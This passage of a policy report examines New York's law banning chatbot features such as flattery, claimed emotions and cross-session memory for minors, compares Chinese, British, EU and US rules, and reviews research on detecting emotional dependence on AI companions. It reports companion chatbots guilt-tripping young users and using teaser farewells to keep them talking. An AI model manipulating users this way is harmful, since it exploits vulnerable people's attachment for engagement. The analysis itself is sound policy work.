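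The remaining item lets the attorney general add other features by regulation if they simulate companionship or deceive minors.

Supporters have given reasons for most of these bans. According to *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026), the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them, using guilt to keep them talking. This is a good reason to forbid claims of emotion and emotional appeals, since De Freitas and colleagues found such appeals in their audit of real companion apps.

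The argument against simulated relationships is that they give a chatbot too much influence. Common Sense Media argues in its fact sheet *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* that children who start with homework and move on to personal topics are more likely to take the replies as advice from a trusted friend. If so, it makes sense for a ban to cover homework tools as well as apps sold as companions. The group's main argument against flattery is that constant validation speeds up attachment, as do emotional mirroring and round-the-clock availability. Supporters have said less about chatbots giving opinions, but a child might well trust a chatbot's "personal" view of her boyfriend as if it came from an older friend's experience.

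Hochul presented the memory rule as a privacy measure. At the signing, she said that chatbots would no longer be allowed to keep sensitive information about a minor's health, LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The rule's text restricts the use of such information, not its storage. Common Sense Media instead counts data retention among the features that simulate companionship. This fits the rest of the list better, because remembering things about someone is part of being their friend.

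The bans on harmful content had the most obvious appeal. Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the Assembly, cited the death of Adam Raine. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigned for the bill, reported that more than 300 New York mental health practitioners supported it.

The list changed before the bill passed. The first version, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), would have stopped chatbots from calling themselves "I" or "me". It would also have let injured users sue, and presumed that a chatbot had contributed to the harm if a user acted on its encouragement to self-harm. Legislators removed these provisions but widened the ban on flattery, which at first covered only outputs that put flattery above the user's safety.

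The final amendments added the exemption for research and technical assistance. They also removed wording from the New York State Senate's second version of the bill that forbade outputs promoting "substantial physical harm to others". As a result, the list of unsafe features covers a chatbot that calls an essay brilliant but does not explicitly cover one that encourages a teenager to attack a classmate. Other laws may cover such encouragement, but its omission from the list is strange.

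Another item forbids outputs that optimize engagement in ways that override the chatbot's safety guardrails. Because these are the company's own guardrails, the item restricts a company less if it has few of them.

### Praise for a child who confides

The law forbids flattery but doesn't define it. According to Brinsa, the Future of Privacy Forum shows how hard it is to separate flattery from encouragement with the example of a girl who tells a chatbot that an older boy has been threatening her. The chatbot replies, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." In ordinary English, flattery is excessive or insincere praise, so a deserved compliment shouldn't count. Popular AI (2026), in *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*, asks whether even "That's a smart question" would be lawful.

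The reply has a clearer problem under the ban on claiming emotions, because the chatbot claims to feel pride, a human emotion. It may also imply a relationship, since people are mostly proud of those they are close to. A chatbot could avoid both problems by saying "Telling someone was the right thing to do." This keeps most of the support and arguably improves it by focusing on the girl's decision rather than the chatbot's approval. She would lose little from the ban here if the model reliably produced such replies, but more if the company made the model curt to be safe.

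### A peanut allergy mentioned yesterday

In the Forum's other example, a child tells a chatbot about a peanut allergy and returns the next day to ask about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The allergy is health information from an earlier session, so the law may forbid the chatbot from using it to warn the child.

The chatbot could still lawfully tell every user that the bar contains peanuts, or ask whether the child has any allergies, since that is not a question about emotions. A parent could also enter the allergy in a separate account, because the rule covers only information acquired "from the user". But these solutions require somebody to anticipate the problem, whereas a chatbot with memory would have handled it automatically.

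In a more serious case, a boy writes on Monday that he wants to die and on Tuesday asks how many pills of a certain medicine are dangerous. Monday's message is mental health information, and S9051B has no exception for safety. An operator could reasonably argue that the bill leaves New York's first companion law in force, including its duty to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts, but a company should not have to rely on that argument to connect the two messages.

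The rule also affects ordinary teaching. It is unclear whether a pupil's trouble with fractions counts as "personal to the user". If it does, a tutor would have to rediscover the problem in every session. The law doesn't define a session either, so closing the app for five minutes might be enough to start a new one.

### Abraham Lincoln and a tutor's opinion

A history app lets pupils question Abraham Lincoln about the Civil War. Everyone in the classroom knows that software is writing the answers. Still, the law forbids outputs suggesting that the chatbot is "a real or fictional individual or character" that is human, and it has no exception for labelled role-play. The company would find it difficult to argue that, in context, nothing suggests the chatbot really is Lincoln, because the law also covers fictional characters, which people usually know aren't real.

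The first version of the bill would have banned every character. The enacted wording allows a character that is not human or alive and has no feelings, such as an unemotional robot. It also appears to allow a chatbot to write a speech for Lincoln, since a written speech does not suggest that the chatbot is giving it. The chatbot could therefore write what Lincoln might have said to a pupil, but perhaps could not answer the pupil as Lincoln. This loss is tolerable for most history lessons, though some pupils will learn more from asking the questions themselves.

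Whether a reply breaks the ban on opinions can depend on a couple of words. If a pupil asks a tutor, "What do you think of my essay?", the reply "I think the second paragraph is weak" looks like a personal opinion, and the law covers opinions that users ask for. "The second paragraph gives no evidence for its claim" makes nearly the same point without presenting it as anyone's view, and is more useful. But some judgements are uncertain, such as which of two endings works better. Without "I think", a guess may sound like a fact, and the pupil may trust it too much.

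### Liability for a single sentence

The law's definition covers design features that produce a forbidden output "at any point" during an interaction. According to Brinsa, the Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether one unexpected output could make an operator liable. An operator could argue that such an output is an accident, not a design feature. The attorney general could respond that a chatbot able to produce the output has the feature, and that "at any point" removes any need to show a pattern.

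The text doesn't require intent or carelessness for liability. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo on an earlier version, objected to strict liability for conduct that deceives nobody. The enacted law dropped the provision for private lawsuits, which the Council also feared, so much now depends on the attorney general's restraint. An official with limited staff is more likely to pursue a company whose bot tells children to keep secrets than one whose bot once praised a poem too warmly, but companies still have to plan for a less restrained official.

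This uncertainty explains some of the concern about useful tools. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, calls the law deeply flawed and warns that companies might have to restrict tutoring tools, homework help and coding assistants. The law doesn't forbid any of these. It exempts a coding assistant that can't discuss anything else, and a general chatbot may explain code to a 15-year-old as long as it doesn't flatter her or claim to be her friend. But it is hard for a company to make sure that a general chatbot never does either.

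### Why engineers can't guarantee it

Before a language model picks its next word fragment, it gives every possible fragment i a score z and converts the scores into probabilities with this formula:

P(fragment i) = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_N))

N is the number of fragments in the model's vocabulary. Since e raised to any power is greater than zero, every fragment has a probability above zero. Training alone can therefore make "I missed you" extremely unlikely after a child's greeting, but not impossible.

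Engineers can block a particular word by setting the probability of chosen text fragments to zero when the model runs, but they cannot block a meaning this way. If they block "proud", the chatbot can still write "It made me so happy that you told me", but it can no longer describe a character in a novel as proud. The abandoned ban on "I" and "me" would have been one of the easier rules to check automatically, although it targeted one of the least harmful features.

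Most companies would therefore add a filter, a second program that checks each reply before the user sees it. Suppose, with hypothetical figures, that a service sends a million replies a day to New Yorkers who haven't passed an age check, and one reply in a thousand breaks the law. The filter catches 99% of the unlawful replies and wrongly blocks 1% of the lawful ones.

| | Replies per day | Blocked | Sent |
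|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful | 1,000 | 990 | 10 |
| Lawful | 999,000 | 9,990 | 989,010 |

Ten unlawful replies still reach users every day. If each one counts as a violation, the maximum penalty is $250,000 a day. About 91% of the replies that the filter blocks are lawful. A stricter filter would let fewer unlawful replies through but block even more lawful ones.

An individual child would rarely see a mistake on any given day. If a share p of the replies that reach users is unlawful, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of seeing at least one in n replies is

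1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is about 1 in 100,000, a child who receives 30 replies a day has about a 10% chance of seeing a mistake over a year. This assumes that mistakes are independent, but in practice they are not, because a teenager who wants a girlfriend will keep trying until the model acts as one. Karami and colleagues found role-play especially effective at getting past a chatbot's disclaimers. The filter's developers must also decide what counts as flattery before they can train it, because the law doesn't define it.

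Better methods can reduce the error rate. For example, Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector to hold a model close to a chosen level of warmth. But lowering a model's average warmth doesn't guarantee that every reply will comply with the law.

The memory rule is an exception, because ordinary software decides which stored information the model receives. If the software leaves out everything from earlier sessions and everything older than twelve hours, the model can't use it. The company can then be sure it complies without judging individual sentences. But the easiest way to comply is to turn off memory for anyone who hasn't passed an age check, which would remove useful information, such as a user's allergy, as well as their secrets.

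### Bans in Connecticut, Britain and Congress

Connecticut's law, which takes effect in 2027, includes a test of what a chatbot is foreseeably capable of doing. Read literally, this test could be stricter than New York's "at any point" wording, since a regulator would not have to wait for a forbidden output. Almost any language model can produce almost any sentence, and a company's own safety tests may show this. The word "foreseeably" gives companies some protection, because they could argue that nobody would have expected a failure that took a determined user hours to produce. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill with a similar test in October 2025, partly because it might have led to a total ban on these products for minors.

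Connecticut is less strict about AI companions that claim to be human. Like Washington, it requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent such claims, according to the law firm ZwillGen. A company that has tested its model and added a good filter could comply even if the model occasionally claims to be human.

The British government plans to ban "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s and to restrict "intimate functionalities" on other chatbots, though as of July it had not defined that term. McStay cites the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's criticism that the plan targets content rather than design. If the ban covers only features that companies designed specifically for sexually explicit interaction, ChatGPT could fall outside it even though people use it for companionship. British guidance on educational products already warns against systems that imply they have emotions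 or try to build personal relationships, and officials could draw on its wording for a broader rule.

The federal GUARD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in late 2025 with bipartisan support, would ban AI companions entirely for under-18s. A 16-year-old in New York can still use a companion that complies with the state's limits, but the GUARD Act would prohibit even that. In *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objects that such bans would deprive young people of support and a place to practise social skills. It also warns that bills meant for companions can cover ordinary assistants. This risk is real, but banning only certain features doesn't avoid it, as New York's broad definition shows.

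The GUARD Act has not become law. The House approved a package of child safety bills in June 2026, but differences with Senate versions left its future unclear, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee has since advanced four proposals, some of which deal with chatbots, and that several senators have called the House package "toothless". A narrower bill introduced in July would require parental safeguards and stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

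### Lists and general standards

A list of banned features lets people outside the company recognise a violation. A parent who finds "Don't tell your mother" in a chat history can tell that something is wrong without an expert. Under a general standard, such as the "reasonable measures" in California's new SB 1119, a regulator has to examine how the company tested and supervised its product. Brinsa prefers New York's focus on what a chatbot tells a child, because a company's written policy against flattery is very little evidence of what its chatbot says in conversation.

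But several items on New York's list are as vague as any general standard. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, republished by ABC News, 2026). A standard of reasonable care is also vague, but it protects a company that has made a serious effort. New York's law uses uncertain terms such as "flattery" and makes companies liable regardless of their effort.

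Some objections rely on strained readings. CCIA, a technology trade association, warned in its *Veto Request on NY S 9051 A 10379* (2026) that the ban on encouraging users to "self-isolate" could prohibit basic public health warnings. The phrase appears between bans on encouraging secrecy and on discouraging help, so a court would probably read it as withdrawing from other people, not staying home while sick. CCIA also objected to the narrower flattery rule that legislators had already replaced.

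More importantly, a list of banned features can miss the tactics that work best. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the farewell that kept people talking longest was "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." The companion claims no feelings or relationship in that message, so New York's law probably allows it. The law forbids "Please don't leave, I need you!", which kept people talking less than half as long. The attorney general can add features to the list, but only if they simulate companionship or deceive minors, and a teaser followed by a real remark arguably does neither.

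The law may also ban features that make some support useful. A therapy chatbot that clinicians had designed and tested for teenagers would probably need to ask about their mood and remember last week's answers. The exemptions don't obviously cover such a chatbot, even if a clinician supervises it. For ordinary companions the loss may be smaller, since warmer chatbots did not improve lasting well-being in the British trial. But that trial studied adults and varied all the warm features together, so it can't show how banning one feature, such as asking users how they are, would affect lonely teenagers.

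Hochul herself has objected to rules that ignore context. In November she vetoed a bill requiring warnings that AI output may be inaccurate, calling it an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). One of her complaints was that it covered artistic content not meant to be factual. S9051B is more flexible for adults, who can get the features back by proving their age, but for minors it treats a chatbot playing Lincoln much like one pretending to be a boyfriend.

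A shorter list of banned features would keep most of the advantages. Outright bans suit sexual content, encouragement of secrecy, pleas not to leave and false answers to a sincere "Are you human?", because a regulator can usually recognise these from a transcript. Flattery and questions about feelings depend much more on context, so a duty to take reasonable measures suits them better. The memory rule needs an exception for the user's safety. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) also favours targeted safeguards over blanket bans, but relies more on parental controls, which help least when parents don't know that their child confides in a chatbot.

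New York's attorney general could solve some of these problems without a new law. The office may issue regulations before January, and could use them to define "flattery" and "session". It would have more trouble creating an exception for the peanut warning, since regulations can interpret a statute but not contradict it.

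## Emotional dependence and the duty to prevent it

China's measures and the proposed EU KIDS Act target emotional dependence itself and leave providers much of the choice of how to prevent it, whereas New York mainly lists banned features. California's new SB 1119 also leaves room for judgement, because it requires reasonable measures and audits. This kind of duty depends on being able to tell dependent users from contented ones, and researchers have only begun to work out how.

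### Dependence, attachment and habit

Emotional dependence here means attachment that the user cannot easily reduce and that harms the user or displaces human contact. Habit, heavy use and attachment do not by themselves make a person dependent. Someone who chats with a companion over breakfast has a habit, and may forget about it on holiday. A novelist who tests dialogue on a chatbot for six hours a day is a heavy user. A widower who looks forward to his evening conversation and would miss it is attached, as people are to friends and pets.

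The World Health Organization makes a similar distinction for video games. Its definition of gaming disorder requires impaired control over gaming, growing priority given to gaming over other activities, and continued play despite harm, normally for at least a year. Hours played are not a criterion. The organization has no equivalent diagnosis for AI companions.

Four criteria come up repeatedly in discussions of dependence. Each has innocent explanations, and a provider can observe some much better than others.

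| Criterion | Example | Another explanation | What a provider can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | The user keeps deleting the app and reinstalling it | A change of mind | Reinstallations, or time limits the user set and then overrode |
| Distress | The user panics during an outage | Ordinary sadness at losing something enjoyable | Messages about missing the companion |
| Displacement of people | The user stops seeing friends | The friends moved away first | Almost nothing, unless the user mentions it |
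| Harm | The user loses sleep or money | Depression that began before the app | Late hours and spending |

Distress is the easiest of these to mistake for dependence. People grieve for a dog without having been unhealthily dependent on it, and participants in the British trial were sadder each Friday even though their social health had not declined.

Researchers can identify overreliance on AI advice by checking whether a person accepts a wrong answer. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that emotional support has no such test, since nobody can say how much comfort is too much. The paper defines emotional overreliance by its character rather than its amount, as reliance that becomes "increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive, or autonomy-reducing". It records harm separately to examine whether overreliance and harm occur together.

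### Signs of overreliance in chat histories

Nguyen and colleagues used conversations that adult users of Replika and Character.AI had donated to an earlier study. After they removed screenshots and pure role-play, 114 transcripts from 110 people remained. They drew on published research to list 35 kinds of harm and 14 behaviours that might signal overreliance. Three to five people labelled the user's messages in each transcript and kept the labels that a majority supported.

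At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63% of the transcripts, while harm linked to the companion appeared in 10.5%. The individual behaviours differ greatly in how worrying they are:

| Behaviour | Times labelled | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing one's private life | 608 | 35 |
| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | 457 | 58 |
| Trusting its personal advice | 201 | 22 |
| Seeking comfort from the AI itself | 178 | 16 |
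| Letting it decide emotional questions | 87 | 13 |
| Claiming that only the AI meets one's needs | 16 | 5 |
| Seeing no need to talk to other people | 5 | 5 |
| Returning compulsively | 1 | 1 |

The two most common behaviours are intended uses of a companion, so most of the people in the 63% were using the product as designed. The behaviours closest to displacement and loss of control were the rarest. Just five transcripts contained 61% of the labelled messages.

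These transcripts were a poor place to look for compulsion. Among the 63 people whose files had usable dates, the median history covered about two and a half hours, which is too short to show someone coming back night after night.

The harm labels have problems too. "Dependency" and "attachment" overlap with the behaviours that were supposed to be separate from harm. The labels also include anger at a bad reply. One man told Replika that his wife had cheated on him, and it asked his name. His distress was real, but he was complaining about poor service more than showing signs of dependence.

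The most attached users may also value their companions most. One woman felt guilty that she had not made more time for hers, a kind of feeling De Freitas's theory of caregiving predicts. She also told the companion that it had saved her and helped keep her alive. If a company had detected her guilt and withdrawn the companion, it might have taken away something that was protecting her.

### How well software can find the signs

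Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether three openly available language models could find the same behaviours. They scored each detector by F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged messages that really show the behaviour) and recall R (the share of real cases that the detector finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one combination of model and prompt scored 0.70 or more and also met a second standard for balanced performance. Choosing the best of many combinations after testing makes this result look somewhat better than it is. The other two behaviours, compulsive return and seeing no need for other people, would matter most to a regulator worried about dependence, but no detector found any cases of either.

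The test also made the behaviours much more common than they are in real conversations, with one positive example for every four negative ones. Letting the AI decide emotional questions, for instance, accounted for only 87 of 12,726 user messages. The best detector for it scored 0.93. If its precision and recall were both 93%, it would find 93 of 100 real cases in the test and wrongly flag about 7 of the 400 other messages, or 1.75%. At those rates, it would produce the following flags in the full set of conversations:

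- Correct flags: 0.93 × 87 ≈ 81
- False flags: 0.0175 × 12,639 ≈ 221

Only about 27% of its flags would then be correct. The real figure might be higher, because the team deliberately chose difficult negatives for half of the test. But a detector can do well on a balanced test and still be wrong about most of the cases it flags in use.

A company could wait until the same user triggered several flags, and the researchers recommend looking for recurring patterns. This helps if the mistakes are random, but much less if a user's theatrical writing keeps triggering the same false alarm.

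### Signs of addiction on Reddit

In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of dependence in Reddit posts about AI companions. They collected 248,830 posts from seven communities and used a language model, Llama 3.3, to extract descriptions of exchanges between a user and a companion. They then used the model to assign each companion one of ten roles, such as friend, soulmate or coach, and to check for signs of addiction. The results rest on the 8,207 descriptions the model extracted, not on the full set of posts.

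The signs came from the psychologist Mark Griffiths's model of behavioural addiction, which has six components: the activity dominates a person's life, changes their mood, takes ever larger amounts to have the same effect, causes distress when it stops, creates conflict with other parts of life, and draws the person back after they quit.

Changes of mood were the most common sign in every role. Companions acting as romantic partners or soulmates more often dominated the user's thoughts. Disruption of daily life appeared in 25% of exchanges with coaches, 19% with guardians and 17% with friends. If this pattern is real, laws that focus on virtual romance may overlook a risk in companions that give advice. But people who look for a coach may already have trouble at work or at home, and the posts can't show whether the trouble began before they used the companion.

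Agarwal and colleagues defined signs of addiction very broadly. One user sent her companion a picture of a burrito and ended up blushing and distracted at work, which they counted as two signs, but a text from a new boyfriend could have the same effect. They also relabelled the component of addiction about needing larger amounts as "attachment to chatbot", although attachment can be strong without growing.

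Human annotators checked the addiction labels on 40 exchanges and agreed with the model 80% of the time. With a sample this small, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 65% to 90%, so a difference of a few points between roles means little. The posts are also unlikely to be typical, because people tend to write about unusually good or bad experiences, and the researchers included Character.AI community posts only if they had many upvotes. The study can suggest which roles deserve closer attention, but it can't show how many users are dependent.

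### China's final measures

China's Interim Measures, which five agencies issued in April 2026, forbid providers from inducing emotional dependence but do not define it. According to the full translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), Article 8 covers excessive pandering to users that induces dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. The Japanese wording suggests that the article applies only when both effects occur. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* treats damage to relationships as an alternative to dependence. If the Japanese wording is right, a regulator has to prove damage to a user's real relationships, which is the criterion providers are least able to observe.

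Article 10 adds that providers may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. They must also be able to warn users about excessive dependence and guide them on emotional boundaries. Other articles set out what a provider must do in particular situations:

| Situation | Duty |
|---|---|
| Any use | Tell users that they are dealing with AI |
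| The user asks to leave | Stop promptly, without prolonging the exchange |
| Each two hours of continuous use | Remind the user to watch the time |
| Signs of excessive dependence or addiction | Remind the user prominently that AI generated the content |
| Extreme swings of emotion | Calm the user and encourage them to seek help |
| Clear signs of suicide, self-harm or serious financial loss | Intervene, and contact a guardian or emergency contact |

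Latham & Watkins list the two-hour reminder among the duties towards dependent users, but the full text of the rules applies it to everyone. It is also milder than the "screen-time limits" in Caixin's *China's First AI Companion Rules to Curb Addiction, Protect Minors* (2026), because an adult can dismiss it and continue.

The required response to dependence, reminding users that a companion is software, is surprisingly weak because most users already know this. The rule on leaving is stronger. It would cover even a companion that answers a goodbye with "one more thing", which New York's list probably allows.

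Users can copy or delete their chat records. Providers need consent to share conversations with third parties, and separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information in those conversations, unless another law provides otherwise.

Minors may not have virtual partners, relatives or other virtual intimate relationships. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other service the measures cover. Providers must also offer a minor mode with optional time limits. Through this mode, guardians can receive safety alerts, see an overview of use, block characters and restrict spending. Providers must give older people guidance and prominent warnings, and answer requests for help.

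If no other law sets a penalty, fines for serious violations or for refusing to correct them range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or about $1,500 to $15,000. They can reach 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health has been harmed. These are small sums for a large company, which has more to fear from an order to suspend the service or from removal from app stores.

### What changed from the draft

The draft, which appears in Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), demanded much more monitoring.

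| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emotional interaction | Continuing emotional interaction |
| Dependence | Assess users' emotions and how dependent they are | Be able to warn of dependence, and act on signs of it |
| Suicide risk | A human takes over the conversation | The provider intervenes and contacts someone |
| After two hours | Remind the user to pause | Remind the user to watch the time |
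| Minors | Guardian's consent for emotional companionship | No virtual intimate relationships; consent for other services under 14 |
| Older users | No simulation of their relatives | Guidance, warnings and help |
| Training on conversations | Separate consent for all of them | Separate consent for sensitive personal information |

Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* predicted that companies would find China's draft rules extremely difficult to put into practice. The final version drops requirements that would have been hard to meet at scale and strengthens protections for children, according to aisafetychina's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

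Removing the duty to assess every user's dependence protects privacy, but it also gives companies a reason not to look for dependence, because their duty to remind dependent users applies only once they have found signs of it. However, a company that doesn't look could struggle to show that it has the ability to warn users, which Article 10 requires.

The change for older users is also a trade-off. The draft would have barred a bereaved mother of 75 from talking to a simulation of her son, but the final text allows it with warnings. The simulation may comfort her or make his death harder to accept, and the trials of companions don't address such cases.

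*人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (Dong and Wang, 2026) criticises the measures for unclear concepts and for using a single standard to identify vulnerable people. It proposes also considering mental state. A severely depressed 35-year-old would then get the special protection that the present rules reserve for the young and the old. However, the provider would have to learn that the user was depressed, and many people confide in a chatbot because they don't want anyone to know.

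### How companies and users responded

When the draft appeared, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that the draft's impact would depend on whether it covered only companions or nearly all chatbots. Large companies acted before a regulator settled this. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen were removing user-created agents. Tencent had removed a similar feature from its assistant, Yuanbao, in June. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March and Qwen about 166 million, according to Just Security, though only some had created a character.

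The measures allowed these companies to keep custom characters for adults if they filed a safety assessment and added the required safeguards. But the companies would have had to judge which characters offered continuing emotional interaction, and removing all of them was simpler. An outcome-based rule can thus lead providers to remove more than the law requires, because they bear the risk of guessing wrong.

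ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its dedicated companion app. In Maoxiang's privacy policy of 15 July, the company stated only that it "may" require age verification. A minor could often avoid the app's minor mode by not choosing it. Children can also register with an adult's identity or phone number. With the mode on, Beijing Daily found just four characters, all tutors. Many smaller apps kept running, so some users may have moved to services with weaker safeguards.

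Some parents were relieved, while users who had lost companions were angry or grieving. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports that some users described an "emotional void". Their distress is evidence of attachment, but it doesn't show that they had been dependent, since people also grieve for relationships that were good for them.

### The KIDS Act and SB 1119

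Article 14 of the proposed KIDS Act concerns features "likely to create emotional dependencies" in minors. Because of the word "likely", a regulator would not need to find a child who is already dependent. The question would be whether a feature tends to create dependence, and the evidence on that is thin. The main trials studied adults, and the British trial did not test features separately. Researchers could hardly assign children at random to a feature they expected to make them dependent.

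Providers would therefore have to rely largely on their own risk assessments. They have the best data but also a commercial interest in finding little risk. A useful assessment would compare versions of one feature and measure more than return visits. For example, a company could test, with consent from teenagers and their parents, whether teenagers who receive fewer unprompted messages sleep longer or find it easier to stop chatting.

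The article also limits cross-session memory but, unlike New York's law, makes an exception for safety. This exception would be hard to define, because remembering that a child is lonely might protect one child but lead another to form a closer bond.

SB 1119's standard of reasonable measures raises a question that American courts know from negligence law, which is how much care is enough. Judge Learned Hand gave a famous answer in 1947. A precaution is required if its burden B is smaller than the probability of harm P multiplied by the size of the loss L:

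B < P × L

Suppose that stopping notifications to minors at night would cost an operator $200,000 a year and prevent 40 serious cases of dependence, each causing $10,000 of harm. The benefit would be $400,000, so the measure looks reasonable. If it prevented only four cases, the benefit would be $40,000 and the measure would not look reasonable. These figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. Courts don't apply the formula mechanically, but it shows why a reasonableness standard still requires evidence.

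An auditor can check whether a company tested its product on the right age group, recorded the results and acted on them. But without a better measure of dependence, an auditor can't certify that the product doesn't cause it, and a company could pass the audit with a poor test that it documented well.

### Duties of care and loyalty

A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. The Kids Online Safety Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would impose this duty on online platforms for their design features. The harms it lists include compulsive usage, meaning persistent use that significantly affects activities such as sleeping, learning or socializing. This is closer to a workable definition than "emotional dependence" because it is based on effects on the user's life outside the app.

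A duty of loyalty addresses conflicts of interest between companies and their users. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued that companies holding intimate data should owe users duties similar to those of doctors and lawyers. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed a duty of loyalty that would forbid companies from designing technology against the interests of the people who trust them.

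Under a duty of care, someone has to show that sending the message "I missed you" foreseeably causes harm, but under a duty of loyalty, it may be enough that the company chose the message because it raised return visits, when it had reason to think users would be better off without it. The duty of loyalty avoids the problem of diagnosing dependence, and it fits the worry that companies profit from attachment.

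But somebody then has to decide what a user's interests are, and a user who enjoys the message might disagree with the regulator. Lina Khan and David Pozen also object to Balkin's proposal because directors already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests can conflict with those of users. A doctor who recommends unnecessary surgery breaks a long-established professional norm, but companion companies have no comparable profession with settled standards, so a court would have to develop standards case by case.

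### A lonely 16-year-old who is doing better at school

A 16-year-old boy with few friends talks to an AI companion for two hours every night. He started in September, and his marks have risen since. He knows it is software, and he sometimes uses it to help him revise.

On these facts he is a heavy user and probably attached, but there isn't enough to call him dependent. His better marks are evidence against harm to his schoolwork, but not against harm to his sleep, and the companion may not have caused them. Whether it displaces human contact depends on what he did before. He may have lost none if he used to watch videos alone in his room, but he has lost some if he gave up football practice to talk to it.

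In China, he couldn't lawfully have a virtual girlfriend or brother, and it is unclear whether the ban on intimate relationships also covers a close virtual friend. At 16 he wouldn't need his parents' consent for services outside the ban, but the provider would have to identify him as a minor and switch him to minor mode. He would get a reminder about the time only if he talked for two hours without a break. On Maoxiang only the tutors would be left, so he could still get help with revision but would no longer have a confidant.

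Under the KIDS Act, his condition would matter less than the likely effect of the product's features on minors. The provider should check whether the companion's memory, simulated affection or notifications tend to make teenagers dependent, and change those that do. His marks would not be enough to decide this, because a feature that helps one boy can harm many others. Limits on memory could also make his companion worse at helping him revise, unless the final law clearly separates educational memory from personal memory.

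SB 1119's standard raises the practical question of what a careful operator would do for a teenager who uses the product this much. Cutting him off would be hard to justify. The operator could stop late notifications, make sure the companion doesn't try to keep him talking when he says goodbye, offer him a bedtime limit, and encourage plans with other people. It could ask him once a month whether he has tried to cut down, how he sleeps, and whether he sees people as often as he would like. If he kept overriding his own limit and said he had stopped going out, a firmer response would be reasonable.

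Nguyen and colleagues similarly recommend small interventions first. For example, if a user keeps asking the AI to decide emotional questions, the AI could ask what the user thinks before giving advice. They argue that a company should need more evidence for more intrusive responses, and that automated detection alone should never justify a drastic one.

### Whether detection requires reading the conversations

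In this case, the operator can get much of what it needs from clock times, settings and the boy's own answers, without analysing what he writes to the companion. Session lengths show heavy use, and a limit that he repeatedly overrides is some evidence of lost control. But the operator would miss a boy who talks for 20 minutes a day and tells the companion that it is the only one he needs.

Finding that boy requires software that analyses his messages. Providers already have to do this to notice signs of suicide, so refusing all analysis is unrealistic. But measuring dependence requires a record built up over weeks, whereas a suicide filter can examine a conversation and then discard the result. A record that identifies dependent users would also show companies which customers will find it hard to cancel. Nguyen and colleagues warn that such profiles could become a form of surveillance, or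 that companies could use them to increase engagement.

A law could reduce this danger by forbidding any commercial use of the score and requiring companies to delete it after a short time. The software could also run on the user's phone and send nothing to the company unless it detected an emergency, though language models good enough for the task may be too large for cheap phones. Nguyen and colleagues ran all models locally so that the donated conversations never reached an outside developer.

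Parental access raises a separate privacy problem. China's measures entitle guardians to an overview of their child's use, which can be limited to the hours spent and the characters the child talked to. A summary of topics would tell the boy's parents more about how he is, but it could also reveal that he is gay when he had told only his companion.

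## What users lose when a companion is changed or withdrawn

On 1 January 2027, New York's second companion law will start to apply to chatbots that people already confide in. A 16-year-old who has talked to a companion for a year may find that it no longer calls itself his friend or asks about things he told it last week. Such limits may keep new users, who never knew the app without them, from forming a bond, but they also take something away from users who already have one.

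Three withdrawals since 2023 give some idea of what this loss is like. Companies made all three decisions themselves, though two came amid regulatory scrutiny or lawsuits.

### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker in Denver, had talked to his Replika for three years and "married" her in the app. In early February 2023, she began to reject his sexual messages. He called her "a shell of her former self" (Tong, 2023, *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*). Luka, Replika's developer, had removed erotic role-play, a subscription feature, worldwide without warning. About 250,000 of Replika's 2 million users were paying subscribers.

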